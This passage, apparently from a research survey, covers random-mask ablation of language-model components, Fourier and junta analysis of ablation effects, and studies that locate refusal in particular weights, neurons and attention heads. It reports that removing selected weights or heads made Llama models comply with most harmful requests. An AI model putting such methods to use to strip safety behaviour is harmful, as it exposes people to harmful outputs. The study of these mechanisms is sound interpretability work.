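Random masks test combinations of components that single removals miss, but masks that remove each component with probability one half may damage a language model too much for anyone to score its output as refusal or compliance. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, removing just 15 percent of components caused a large drop in accuracy in two image classifiers, though not in a third, a transformer. They chose to remove 5 or 10 percent of components in image models and 2.5 percent in language models.

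They also tried halving the output of each chosen component in a small image classifier, instead of setting it to zero. Their fitted scores then had a correlation of more than 0.75 with the outcomes for most rates from 1 to 40 percent. Scores from halving also predicted the effects of zeroing, so halving may be a way to test larger sets of components without destroying the model. Whether this carries over to refusal would need to be checked.

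Light ablation often misses the components that matter. At a rate of 2 percent, it removes about 20 of 1,024 heads. If refusal needs every one of twelve particular heads, a random mask at this rate leaves all twelve intact with probability $0.98^{12}$, or 78 percent. A researcher who tries one mask and sees no change has therefore learned very little. Thirteen such masks in a row without a failure would make this dependence unlikely, since it would produce that result only about 4 percent of the time.

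Redundancy among the twelve components makes failures much rarer. If the model keeps refusing until three of them are ablated, only about 0.15 percent of masks end refusal. The function is still a 12-junta, but an experiment with a few hundred random masks would probably find no mask that ends refusal.

### The slope of the survival curve

Running random masks at several ablation rates gives a curve that shows how often the behaviour survives. Let $p$ be the probability that each component stays intact. For a monotone behaviour, the Russo–Margulis formula connects the slope of this curve to total influence:

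$$\frac{d}{dp}\Pr_p[f = 1] = \sum_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the behaviour survives, and the influences are for masks at the same $p$. To see why, raise $p$ by a tiny amount. Each component then has a tiny extra chance of being on instead of off, and this changes the outcome only if that component is pivotal. Because the behaviour is monotone, all such changes are in the same direction and simply add up.

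If refusal needs all twelve heads, the survival rate is $p^{12}$ and the slope is $12p^{11}$, which is 9.6 at a 2 percent ablation rate. An experimenter could estimate the slope by measuring survival at ablation rates of 2 and 4 percent, where it would be about 78 and 61 percent. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives an average slope of 8.6, and with 1,000 masks at each rate the standard error would be about 1. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) includes a form of the formula that needs only one ablation rate, in which the slope is the covariance between survival and the number of intact components, divided by $p(1-p)$.

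A slope above 12 would rule out a 12-junta. A low slope is harder to interpret, because a function that depends on every head can also have one. For the majority of 1,025 heads, the curve is practically flat at 2 percent ablation, since removing about 20 heads leaves a large majority intact. Survival falls from 99 percent to 1 percent as the share of intact heads drops from about 54 to 46 percent. Light ablation would miss this fall, and ablating enough heads to see it might leave a model that no longer produces sentences.

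Steepness alone does not identify the shape either. According to *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011), majority has the largest total influence of any monotone function when each head is removed with probability 1/2, so the slope at that rate is at most 25.5 for 1,025 heads. The slope can be far higher at other rates. For example, a behaviour that needs all 1,024 heads has a slope of 377 when each head is removed with probability 1/1,024.

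The formula also assumes monotonicity, meaning that removing more components never restores the behaviour. Self-repair, in which other components partly offset an ablation, can violate this assumption. Gains and losses then cancel, and the slope gives only a lower limit on total influence. For example, if two heads cancel each other, so that the behaviour survives with both or neither, the slope at 50 percent ablation is zero even though the total influence is 2. It is therefore worth recording how often removing another component restores a behaviour that had ended.

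### What becomes of the theorems

The Kahn–Kalai–Linial and Friedgut theorems have versions for unequal odds. Lifshitz and Minzer (2019) explain in *Noise Sensitivity on the p-Biased Hypercube* that these versions become very weak, and often meaningless, when the odds are close to 0 or 1. The proofs rely on an inequality about how noise smooths out a function's peaks, and this smoothing takes more noise when ablation is rarer.

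Liu and Meng (2026), in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, give an example that translates directly into ablation. Suppose a behaviour needs every one of 1,024 heads, and each head is removed with probability $p = 1/1{,}024$. On average one head is removed, and the behaviour survives on 37 percent of masks. The biased versions of the theorems measure influence by redrawing each head's state at the same odds instead of flipping it, which multiplies the slope by $2p(1-p)$. The slope of 377 becomes a total influence of 0.74, which is low and does not grow with the number of heads. With fair-coin masks, Friedgut's theorem would then guarantee a close approximation by a junta whose size also did not grow. Here no small junta comes close, because someone who knew the state of fewer than about 315 heads could do no better than always guess that the behaviour has ended,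 which is right 63 percent of the time.

Friedgut conjectured in 1999, and Liu and Meng proved, that if a monotone behaviour has low total influence of this redrawn kind under light ablation, its outcome on nearly all masks can be predicted from a list of small cut sets. The prediction is that the behaviour ends when every component in at least one of the sets is off. The list may be very long and may cover the whole model, as in the example, where it consists of 1,024 cut sets with one head each. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) gave an intermediate result, showing that a few components are enough to determine the outcome on an average mask, but different masks may need different components.

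Filmus and Minzer (2026), in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, lowered the bound on the size of the cut sets to $2^{O(K/\varepsilon)}$, where $K$ is the redrawn total influence and $\varepsilon$ is the share of masks that the list may get wrong. They also showed that no bound of a lower order is possible. Their result extends to behaviours that are not monotone, with an ordered list of rules in place of the list of cut sets. Each rule applies when every component in some small set is off, and the first rule that applies gives the outcome.

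As with the fair-coin theorems, the bounds are too large to be useful for a real model. Even if the constant in the exponent were 1, a total influence of 1 and an error of 10 percent would allow cut sets of $2^{10}$ heads, which is all 1,024 in the model. But the theorem does affect how we should read experiments, because when masks are mostly intact and influence is low, we should expect to find small cut sets whether the behaviour depends on a dozen components or on all of them.

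### Estimating influences from random masks

One batch of random masks also gives an estimate of every component's influence. Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, notes that for a monotone function on fair-coin masks, a component's influence is the survival rate when it is intact minus the survival rate when it is off. The same is true at any ablation rate, provided components are switched off independently.

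Smaller influences take more masks to measure. With 1,000 masks at a 2 percent rate, each head is off in only about 20, so the standard error of its estimated influence is about 0.09 if refusal survives under about 78 percent of the masks. Twelve heads, all necessary for refusal, would have influences of 0.80 each and would stand out. Measuring an influence of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 21,000 masks.

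The 512 backup pairs show why it is useful to estimate each head's influence. At a 2 percent ablation rate, that behaviour survives on 81 percent of masks, close to the 78 percent for twelve necessary heads, but each paired head's influence is only 0.016. A 4 percent ablation rate also distinguishes the two rules, since survival falls to 44 percent for the pairs and 61 percent for the twelve heads.

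Regression estimates all of these effects together. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out exactly what it recovers. Their switches represent training examples instead of components. In the experiments they analyse, researchers train a model many times on random subsets of the data, then predict its output on a test example with a linear formula called a datamodel, based on which training examples were in the subset. The mathematics is the same for ablation. With $x_i = 1$ for an intact component and 0 for an ablated one, the best linear fit is

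$$f(x) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i, \qquad \theta_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i = 0].$$

Each $\theta_i$ is a rescaled Fourier coefficient for a single component, in an expansion adjusted to the ablation rate. For a monotone behaviour, $\theta_i$ is also the component's influence. The average squared error of the fit equals the total Fourier weight on sets of two or more components, so it measures how much of the behaviour comes from interactions.

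Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to estimate this error without fitting the formula. They measure noise stability at a few noise levels and fit a quadratic curve to the results, which separates the weight on single switches from the rest. For a precision of $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ runs regardless of the number of switches $n$, while a full regression takes up to $n/\varepsilon^2$. They tried the method on datamodels for 1,000 test examples, and interactions accounted for less than a tenth of the total weight in almost half of the datamodels.

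Shah and colleagues ablated 2.5 percent of the components in each of two language models and used linear regression to predict the output from the mask of ablated components. On new masks, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.85 for GPT-2 on simple stories and 0.66 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on yes-or-no questions. The linear formula therefore captured roughly 72 and 44 percent of the variation. Some of the rest must come from errors in the estimated coefficients rather than interactions between components, because the regressions fitted more than 50,000 coefficients from 100,000 or 200,000 masks.

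A linear fit that is good at one ablation rate can still badly mispredict the effect of larger removals. Suppose refusal survives if at least six of eleven heads are intact. At 2 percent ablation, each head has an influence below one in a million, yet removing any six ends refusal. Saunshi and colleagues prove that in threshold rules like this, the effect of removing a group can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. They also warn that, in principle, a function can behave very differently at $p = 0.5$ and at $p = 0.6$.

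Their analysis suggests a partial remedy: scoring the behaviour in log-odds instead of as a rate. Removing a contributing head barely changes a refusal rate that is already near 100 percent, but the log-odds of refusing can keep falling with each removal. In one of their examples, the probability is a logistic function of the share of intact switches, so the log-odds are exactly linear in that share. Small contributions might then be visible long before the model stops refusing.

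Each backup pair or larger group needs its own coefficient, and methods such as compressed sensing and ProxySPEX search for the few large coefficients without estimating all of them. Learning the whole ablation function is much harder. Biau's upper bound on the error for monotone functions shrinks only as the inverse square root of the logarithm of the number of masks, so an experimenter with 1,000 masks would need $10^{12}$ to halve it.

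### Testing for a junta directly

Deciding whether a function is a junta can take far fewer masks than learning the function. In junta testing, an algorithm chooses which masks to try and must distinguish $k$-juntas from functions that are far from every $k$-junta. One approach starts with two masks that give different outcomes and changes one into the other a block of components at a time, to find a block that affects the outcome. If the search finds more than $k$ such blocks, the function is not a $k$-junta. For a fixed precision, the best testers need on the order of $k \log k$ masks, regardless of the model's size.

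Nearly every head in a real model probably has some slight effect, so a more suitable test is tolerant junta testing, which distinguishes functions close to a $k$-junta from those far from every $k$-junta. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, give an algorithm that chooses each mask based on earlier results and uses about $2^{k^{1/3}}$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm that fixes all its masks in advance needs at least about $2^{\sqrt k}$. Neither figure depends on the total number of components, but both assume that closeness means agreement on fair-coin masks, which would turn off about half the components of a language model.

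An experimenter who already has twelve candidate heads can use a simpler check. The experimenter tosses a coin for each of the twelve to decide whether to ablate it, draws two independent light masks for the other 1,012 heads, and compares the two outcomes. If the outcomes differ in 5 percent of such pairs, then some function of the twelve heads alone predicts the outcome correctly on at least 95 percent of masks of this kind. The check means little if the behaviour survives on nearly every mask, so the experimenter must also show that removing some or all of the twelve ends the behaviour. The result applies only to the ablation rate used for the other heads.

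The number of runs is manageable. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a similar procedure for input features in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They keep a chosen set of features, add others at random, and count how often the prediction stays the same. To estimate that share to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of a larger error, they need $\log(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, that is 738 samples, regardless of the number of features. The same formula applies to pairs of masks. Checking only that twelve intact heads preserve refusal takes fewer runs, because 299 random masks without a failure give 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of such masks would end it.

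### Controls

Besides a coherence score, every mask in such a study needs a set of comparison prompts. Shah and colleagues count an edit as successful only if it changes the output on target examples and leaves it nearly unchanged on reference examples. For refusal, the reference examples would include harmless requests and ordinary questions. When Shah and colleagues switched off eight filters in their image classifier, its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences fell from 66 to 20 percent while overall accuracy held steady. The damage was specific, but recognising fences may still depend on more than those eight filters.

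Researchers should choose components using one set of prompts and masks and test them using another. If there were no real effects and the standard error were 0.09, the largest of 1,024 estimated influences would still typically be close to 0.3 by chance. Random comparison sets like Li and Subramani's should preferably match the chosen set's layers as well as its mix of components, and researchers need many such sets to see how much the damage varies. Researchers should also repeat the main test with different replacement values to check for spoofing.

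A study that finds no effect should report what effects it could have detected. If refusal survives 500 random masks, with each head having a 2 percent chance of removal in each mask, that is overwhelming evidence against refusal depending on twelve heads that are all necessary. But if the model could lose any two of the twelve and still refuse, the same result would occur almost half the time.

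## What has random ablation found in language models?

Researchers have used random masks mainly to study ordinary abilities such as arithmetic, coding and answering history questions. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring the Fourier spectrum of an ablation function.

### Estimating a spectrum over attention heads

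With 96 switches there are $2^{96}$ Fourier coefficients, so an algorithm can at best find the large ones. SPEX, an earlier algorithm from the same group, assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets. For 100 switches, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five of them. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes a hierarchy, meaning that if a set of switches has a large coefficient, smaller sets inside it tend to have large ones too. The two-head backup fits this assumption because each head's own coefficient is as large as the pair's, but a parity of twelve heads doesn't, because its only non-zero coefficient belongs to all twelve together.

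The algorithm draws random masks, with each switch equally likely to be on or off, and records the model's score under each mask. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the score by checking which heads are intact, one after another, and boosting adds up the predictions of many trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The last step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. Suppose a tree asks whether head $i$ is intact, and its two branches predict $T_{\text{on}}$ and $T_{\text{off}}$. With $x_i = 1$ for intact and $-1$ for ablated, the tree's prediction is

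$$T(x) = \frac{T_{\text{on}} + T_{\text{off}}}{2} + x_i\,\frac{T_{\text{on}} - T_{\text{off}}}{2}.$$

Every branch at the bottom of the tree is a constant. Applying the formula upwards from there gives the coefficients of the whole tree, and adding up the coefficients from all the trees gives the estimated spectrum. On text and image tasks, the largest 200 or so coefficients predicted the model's output about as well as the full set.

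Butler and colleagues tested attention heads using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They worked on three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads, and ran 5,000 masks per group. A typical mask set half of the 96 heads to zero and left the other layers alone, so about 5 percent of the model's heads were off. They scored each mask by the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions.

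Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that heads in the first three layers contributed largely independently. Interactions took up more of the spectrum in deeper layers, where most of the contribution came from heads in the same layer. When they used the spectrum to choose which heads to keep, the reduced model sometimes did better on the remaining questions than the intact model. Removing a head can therefore help, so this ablation function is not monotone.

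Part of the interaction within layers may come from the method. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the combined output of the layer's remaining heads, doubling it if half the heads were left. Each head's contribution then depends on how many others in the layer are intact, which alone produces interactions. But they did this at every depth, so it does not obviously explain why the interaction increases in deeper layers.

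The design can't detect interactions between distant layers because it never ablates heads in both at once. Boosted trees also do badly when the large coefficients don't form a hierarchy, as Butler and colleagues confirmed on an invented function. Their evidence for hierarchy comes from words and image patches, and attention heads might behave differently.

### Finding a few important heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched all the heads of a model at once, but only for individual effects. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if mask $i$ ablates head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the model's accuracy under that mask. With $M$ masks, they chose the baseline $\beta_0$ and the effects $\theta_j$ to minimise

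$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \theta_j a_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

The second term penalises non-zero effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The five heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

The method assumes that only a few heads matter much and that their effects roughly add up. Bair and colleagues claim this additivity only when few heads are removed, so their masks each ablate 1 to 5 percent of heads. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 masks that each ablated 2 percent of heads, so each head was ablated in only about two masks. With so few measurements, the method can work only if a handful of heads have much larger effects than the rest.

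They then removed the five heads and tested the model on full benchmarks. The table gives the average fall in percentage points alongside the fall on four general benchmarks.

| Ability | Llama-3.1-8B | General scores | Qwen-2.5-7B | General scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.6 | 1.0 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 11.7 | 0.7 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Producing swear words | 80.0 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
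| Rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 | 27.7 | 3.6 |

Removing five random heads from the Llama model lowered its GSM8K score by only 6.0 points. Replacing the five mathematics heads with their mean outputs instead of zeros still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the choice of replacement value explains little of the effect.

Swearing is the ability closest to a safety behaviour. The model was prompted to list swear words and scored on how many it produced. A model that had started to refuse would therefore get the same low score as one that had lost the ability to list them.

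Whether the five mathematics heads form a cut set depends on how many problems the model must still solve for the behaviour to count as surviving. The intact Llama model solved 78.5 percent of the GSM8K problems. If it must solve at least half, two of the heads are already a cut set, because removing them lowers the score by 35 percentage points. But the model still solved about 38 percent with all five heads removed, so the ability was not eliminated entirely.

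In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task heads but removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly. They describe the task heads as necessary but not sufficient, so these heads are not a path set either. The result is weak evidence about how many heads mathematics depends on, since the model may have stopped working altogether.

Some heads seem to be needed for almost everything. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and exclude them from their lists. Removing one such head in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, coding by 63.4 and general scores by 37.9. On GSM8K the model often repeated a single sentence, and on MBPP it kept giving the same prime-testing function, whatever the problem. Its average score for swearing and rhyming, however, hardly changed.

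Universal heads would complicate a study of refusal. Removing one could end refusal simply by breaking the model, and the head would then look like a cut set of size one. A second head in the same layer is nearly as important. If coherent output needs both, three-quarters of masks that remove each head independently with probability one half would make the output incoherent.

The identity of the five task heads is also less certain than the size of their effect. Bair and colleagues compared their lists for GSM8K with a ranking from 1,024 single ablations. On average, lists based on 100 masks contained a third of that ranking's top five heads, and lists based on 300 masks contained about half. Two heads account for most of the damage, and the effects of the other three are too small to rank reliably.

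### When effects do not add up

Bair and colleagues searched for mathematics heads without modelling interactions between heads, and did almost as well as ProxySPEX, which does model them. Using 300 masks over the whole model, they found five heads whose removal lowered mathematics performance by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX used 500 masks in layers 14 to 16, where the two most important heads are, and found a set whose removal lowered performance by 41.9 points.

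Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, picked five heads for each of several simple tasks in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then measured the effect of removing each of the 31 possible combinations. For questions about the properties of numbers in Llama-3-8B, removing the heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by a total of 0.631. Removing all five together lowered it by 0.545, so adding up the single effects is a fair approximation there. Quirke also ran random masks with 8 or 32 heads off, and sparse regression on the results recovered the dominant heads but not every set of five.

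The effects of removing individual heads do not simply add up when some heads back up others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eleven heads in GPT-2-small, on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three of them normally supply the name and the other eight are backups. Removing the three lowered the model's margin in favour of the right name by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding up the effects of single removals. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive, so a check on random heads would not have revealed the problem. Masks that remove few heads would rarely reveal it either, because at a 2 percent ablation rate only about 2 percent of masks would turn off two or more of the eleven.

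*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures interactions between pairs of components directly. For components A and B, it adds the scores with only A off and only B off, then subtracts the scores with both off and with neither off. In GPT-2-small, this showed that one early feed-forward block partly compensates for two others. Averaging this quantity over all settings of the other components would give $-4$ times the pair's Fourier coefficient, but the paper measures it only with all the other components on, which may give a very different value.

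### Do different prompts use the same components?

An ability can depend on the same few components for every prompt, or on a different few each time. Li and Subramani studied this for six tasks in five models, though without random masks. They used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for each of 1,000 examples, and kept the top 10 percent per example. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half the examples. They call a circuit consistent if it includes most of the components kept for each example, and specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

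| | Share of an example's list that the circuit covers | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. A second method of estimating importance gave the same pattern, with extra damage of 5.4 and 26.8 points. But the two methods often disagreed about which components belonged to a circuit. Their circuits for the same task overlapped less than the first method's circuits for two different tasks did.

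These results seem to conflict with those of Bair and colleagues, who found that removing five heads barely affected other abilities. The likely reason is that the two groups removed different kinds of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were whole feed-forward blocks. Bair and colleagues removed only heads, and had already excluded the universal ones. Arithmetic also stood out in Li and Subramani's results, where removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95 percent on addition and 25 percent on other tasks.

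The result for neurons affects what "depends on a few" means, because each refusal might depend on only a few neurons, but different ones for each request. The ablation function for any single prompt would then be close to a small junta, while the refusal rate over many prompts could depend on thousands of neurons. A study should therefore estimate influences separately for each kind of request before averaging over them.

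### Spectra over tokens and neuron activity

Haris and colleagues measured noise stability in language models by disturbing the input tokens and leaving the network intact. An ablation experiment disturbs the network's components instead. Their finding that a few tokens have most of the influence is therefore not evidence that a few heads do, because a model could base its answer on five words and still need hundreds of heads to process them.

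Their results do support noise stability as a measurement tool. They used it to calculate an upper limit on the Fourier weight of sets of 15 or more tokens. The limit was about a tenth of the one calculated from total influence for RoBERTa, and about a sixth for GPT-2. The same calculation would work for masks over attention heads.

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, looked more directly at components. They recorded which neurons in one layer of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier were active, and looked for large Fourier coefficients in the resulting patterns. Some of these coefficients involved sets of four neurons. For one sentence, changing a single neuron altered the predicted sentiment, but changing it together with two others did not, so a study of single neurons would have overstated that neuron's importance.

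They used only activity patterns that occur on real text, arguing that evenly random patterns reveal almost nothing about how a network normally works. This is a serious objection to masks that give each component a 50% chance of being switched off, and a reason to ablate only a small fraction of components at a time. But with real patterns, the analysis cannot tell apart neurons that always fire together. Random masks avoid this problem because the experimenter switches each component independently.

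### An experiment on refusal

There seems to be no published estimate of such a spectrum for refusal, and probably none for honesty or deception. Studies of refusal typically score heads by ablating them one at a time, then add them to a set greedily, as *SafeSeek* (2026) describes. Others, such as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), select heads that contribute to a refusal direction and compare them with random heads. Neither design averages over random masks, but the methods above would make this possible.

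In Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenter could first identify the universal heads and never ablate them. The main run would use 10,000 masks at a 2 percent ablation rate and 10,000 at 4 percent, replacing each ablated head's output with its mean. At 4 percent, each head would be off in about 400 masks, so the standard error of its influence would be at most about 0.025. A smaller batch with resampled outputs would test whether the results depend on the replacement value.

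Under each mask, the model would receive about 100 harmful requests, some harmless ones and a few ordinary questions. The experimenter would record the refusal rate, the log-odds of refusing and a separate score for coherence. Simply discarding the masks that make the model incoherent would be a mistake, because the switches in the remaining masks would no longer be independent.

Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds to test each mask on 120 multiple-choice questions, using one H100 chip. At that speed, 20,000 masks would take about nine and a half hours. Full answers take much longer to generate, so it would make sense to score most masks from the first few tokens and check those scores against full answers for a few hundred masks.

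To measure noise stability, the experimenter could redraw a tenth, a quarter or half of the on/off switches in 1,000 of the masks, using the original odds. This must turn some heads back on. Jin and colleagues contrast this kind of noise, which only shrinks Fourier weight, with masking that only removes things, which moves the weight from large sets to their subsets.

The table shows what to expect if refusal followed one of five simple rules exactly. The last column gives the largest share of the variation between masks that a linear formula could explain.

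| The model refuses as long as | Refusal survives, 2% ablated | Refusal survives, 4% ablated | Influence of each relevant head, 4% ablated | Linear share, 4% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one particular head is intact | 98% | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| all of twelve particular heads are intact | 78% | 61% | 0.64 | 79% |
| at least ten of twelve particular heads are intact | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.06 | 16% |
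| each of 512 pairs has an intact head | 81% | 44% | 0.02 | 5% |
| more than half of all heads are intact | 100% | 100% | practically 0 | no variation |

If refusal needed all twelve heads, they would be obvious. If it needed only ten of the twelve, about 107 of the 10,000 masks at 4 percent would stop refusal. Each of the twelve heads would be off in at least a quarter of those failures, compared with 4 percent of all masks, so they would still stand out. With 512 backup pairs, no single head would stand out, but refusal would become much rarer at the higher rate and a linear formula would predict almost nothing. Together, these three results would be good evidence that refusal is spread over many heads.

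If no mask ended refusal, the experiment would need a second stage. The experimenter would pick the 96 heads with the largest effects on the log-odds of refusing, wherever they were in the network, and make 5,000 new masks, tossing a coin in each mask to decide whether to ablate each head. This would ablate about 48 heads at a time, as Butler and colleagues did, and ProxySPEX could estimate the spectrum. Suppose refusal ended only when at least six of twelve particular heads were off. The light masks would almost never end it, but 61 percent of the coin-toss masks would if all twelve heads were among the 96. None of the coin-toss masks would end refusal if it followed the majority rule or the tribes function, so this stage could not distinguish between those two.

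A study of lying or honesty would also need to measure whether the model still gives the right answer under each mask when asked plainly. Otherwise, a mask that destroyed the model's knowledge of a fact would seem to leave its lying intact.

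## Does refusal depend on a few attention heads or neurons?

There is no random-mask study of refusal to draw on, so the evidence comes from experiments that score a model's components, select the highest-scoring ones, and then remove them or copy them into another model. Three studies from 2024 took this approach and concluded that refusal depends on a small part of the network. One examined individual weights, another neurons, and the third attention heads.

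### The case for concentration

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusal and little else in Llama-2-7B-chat and its 13B sibling. A weight is one number in one of the model's matrices, and a single neuron has thousands of them. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they estimated how much zeroing it would change the model's loss $L$ on a set of refusals:

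$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|.$$

They calculated the same score on answers to ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary answers. Zeroing these weights, which made up under 3 percent of the 7B model, raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90 percent. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent for the intact model.

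When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without the subtraction, refusal also disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 35 percent. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, including nonsense. At any given level of accuracy, removing the attention heads whose activations best distinguished harmful from harmless requests ended fewer refusals than removing the weights left after the subtraction.

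The selected weights are a cut set for refusal, but a large one, since 3 percent of this model's weights is nearly 200 million. The procedure also ranks weights within each row of each matrix, so the set is probably spread over most of the heads and neurons. Refusal may therefore involve almost every component even though it depends on a small share of the weights.

These weights also don't seem to be a path set. Wei and colleagues froze the 48 percent of weights that scored highest for refusal and fine-tuned the rest on 50 ordinary instructions. The model then complied with 91 percent of harmful requests, the same as with nothing frozen. This is not quite the test that the definition requires, because fine-tuning changes the other weights instead of switching them off. But it shows that refusal can fail even when the weights that look most important for it don't change.

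Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, asked which neurons are enough to make an unsafe model safer. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained each one further to prefer harmless answers. Both stages changed only a scaling factor for each neuron. They ran the two versions of each model on the same text and scored every neuron by the root-mean-square difference between its activations in the two versions.

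The researchers tested the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, 3 to 6 percent of the total, while the less safe version wrote answers one token at a time. Before each token, they ran the safer version on the text so far and copied its activations for those neurons into the less safe version. A separate model then rated how harmful the answers were. Copying these activations recovered over 90 percent of the safer version's performance. Copying activations for random neurons instead, with the same number from each layer, had no effect. Retraining with five different random seeds gave sets of top-scoring neurons that overlapped by more than 95 percent.

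The 90 percent figure seems to compare raw ratings, which slightly overstates the result. The patch improved Gemma's rating from −8.2 to −12.6. The safer version scored −13.6, so the patch closed 81 percent of the gap. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, it closed 71 to 82 percent of the gap in the three models.

This is evidence for a path set, if "off" means that a neuron has the activation it would have in the less safe version. But the two versions share all their attention weights, which stayed in use throughout. The copied activations also carry information that other neurons in the safer version had already computed. Chen and colleagues therefore found a set of neurons that carries most of what one round of safety training added, but this does not show that refusal needs only these neurons.

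In another experiment, relevant to cut sets, they replaced the activations of about 15,000 neurons in the safety-trained models with those from a version trained for helpfulness. Harm ratings rose by 9.7 points in Llama, 7.4 in Mistral and only 2.8 in Gemma. Because the new activations come from a model trained to help, they may add a push towards compliance as well as remove one towards refusal.

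Later estimates of the number of safety neurons vary with the definition. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the published version of Chen and colleagues' paper, keeps the figure of about 5 percent. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts it below 1 percent. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes a very small set of safety neurons shared across languages. Its tests suppress neurons as well as activating them, and suppression can reveal a cut set.

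*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a stricter design to study models that process images as well as text. It fixes each candidate neuron at its mean activation and compares the resulting drop in refusal with the drops for 300 control neurons from similar layers. This guards against chance findings and some artefacts of zeroing. But because it tests neurons one at a time, it can show that a neuron contributes to refusal without identifying a cut set or a path set.

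The most striking claim that refusal depends on a few components comes from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b. Each model has 1,024 attention heads. The paper's main form of ablation makes a head give equal weight to every earlier position, so it still adds an output but can no longer pick out particular words. For each harmful request, Zhou, Yu and colleagues found the head whose ablation most changed the model's next-token probabilities, and ablated it. Compliance rose from 4 to 64 percent in Llama and from 27 to 55 percent in Vicuna.

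Those figures do not show that ablating any one head would disable refusal in general, because the ablated head can differ from request to request. To test this, Zhou and colleagues looked for the heads whose ablation most changed the model's internal representation of a whole set of harmful requests. Ablating the top head in Llama raised compliance by 63 percentage points on one set of requests and 58 on another. Ablating three heads raised it by 72 and 68 points. When they ablated more than three, compliance started to fall because the model produced nonsense, which they scored as a failure to comply.

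They also ablated every head in turn, which serves as a control. Most ablations had a negligible effect, and the most important head was in one of the first layers. Ablating the safety heads lowered general test scores only slightly. If refusal survives only when the model refuses at least half the requests, a single head is a cut set for this kind of ablation.

The result almost disappears when heads are ablated by shrinking their outputs towards zero. When Zhou and colleagues did this to between one and five heads chosen for the whole set, compliance changed by at most 3 points. The two kinds of ablation also gave top-ten lists that barely overlapped. Zhou and colleagues propose that safety heads extract information about harmful content, and that equal attention averages this information away. They add that redundancy may hide the importance of some heads. Spoofing is another possibility,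 because a head with equal attention still writes to the residual stream. Replacing the same head's output with its mean, or with its output on another harmful request, would help decide between these explanations.

Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in the safety-trained model with those from before safety training, and the model stayed almost as safe. Safety training therefore did not store the tendency to refuse in the important head. The head probably supplies information that later parts of the network need in order to refuse. It could then be a cut set, but it would be far from a path set.

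### A gate head and its amplifiers

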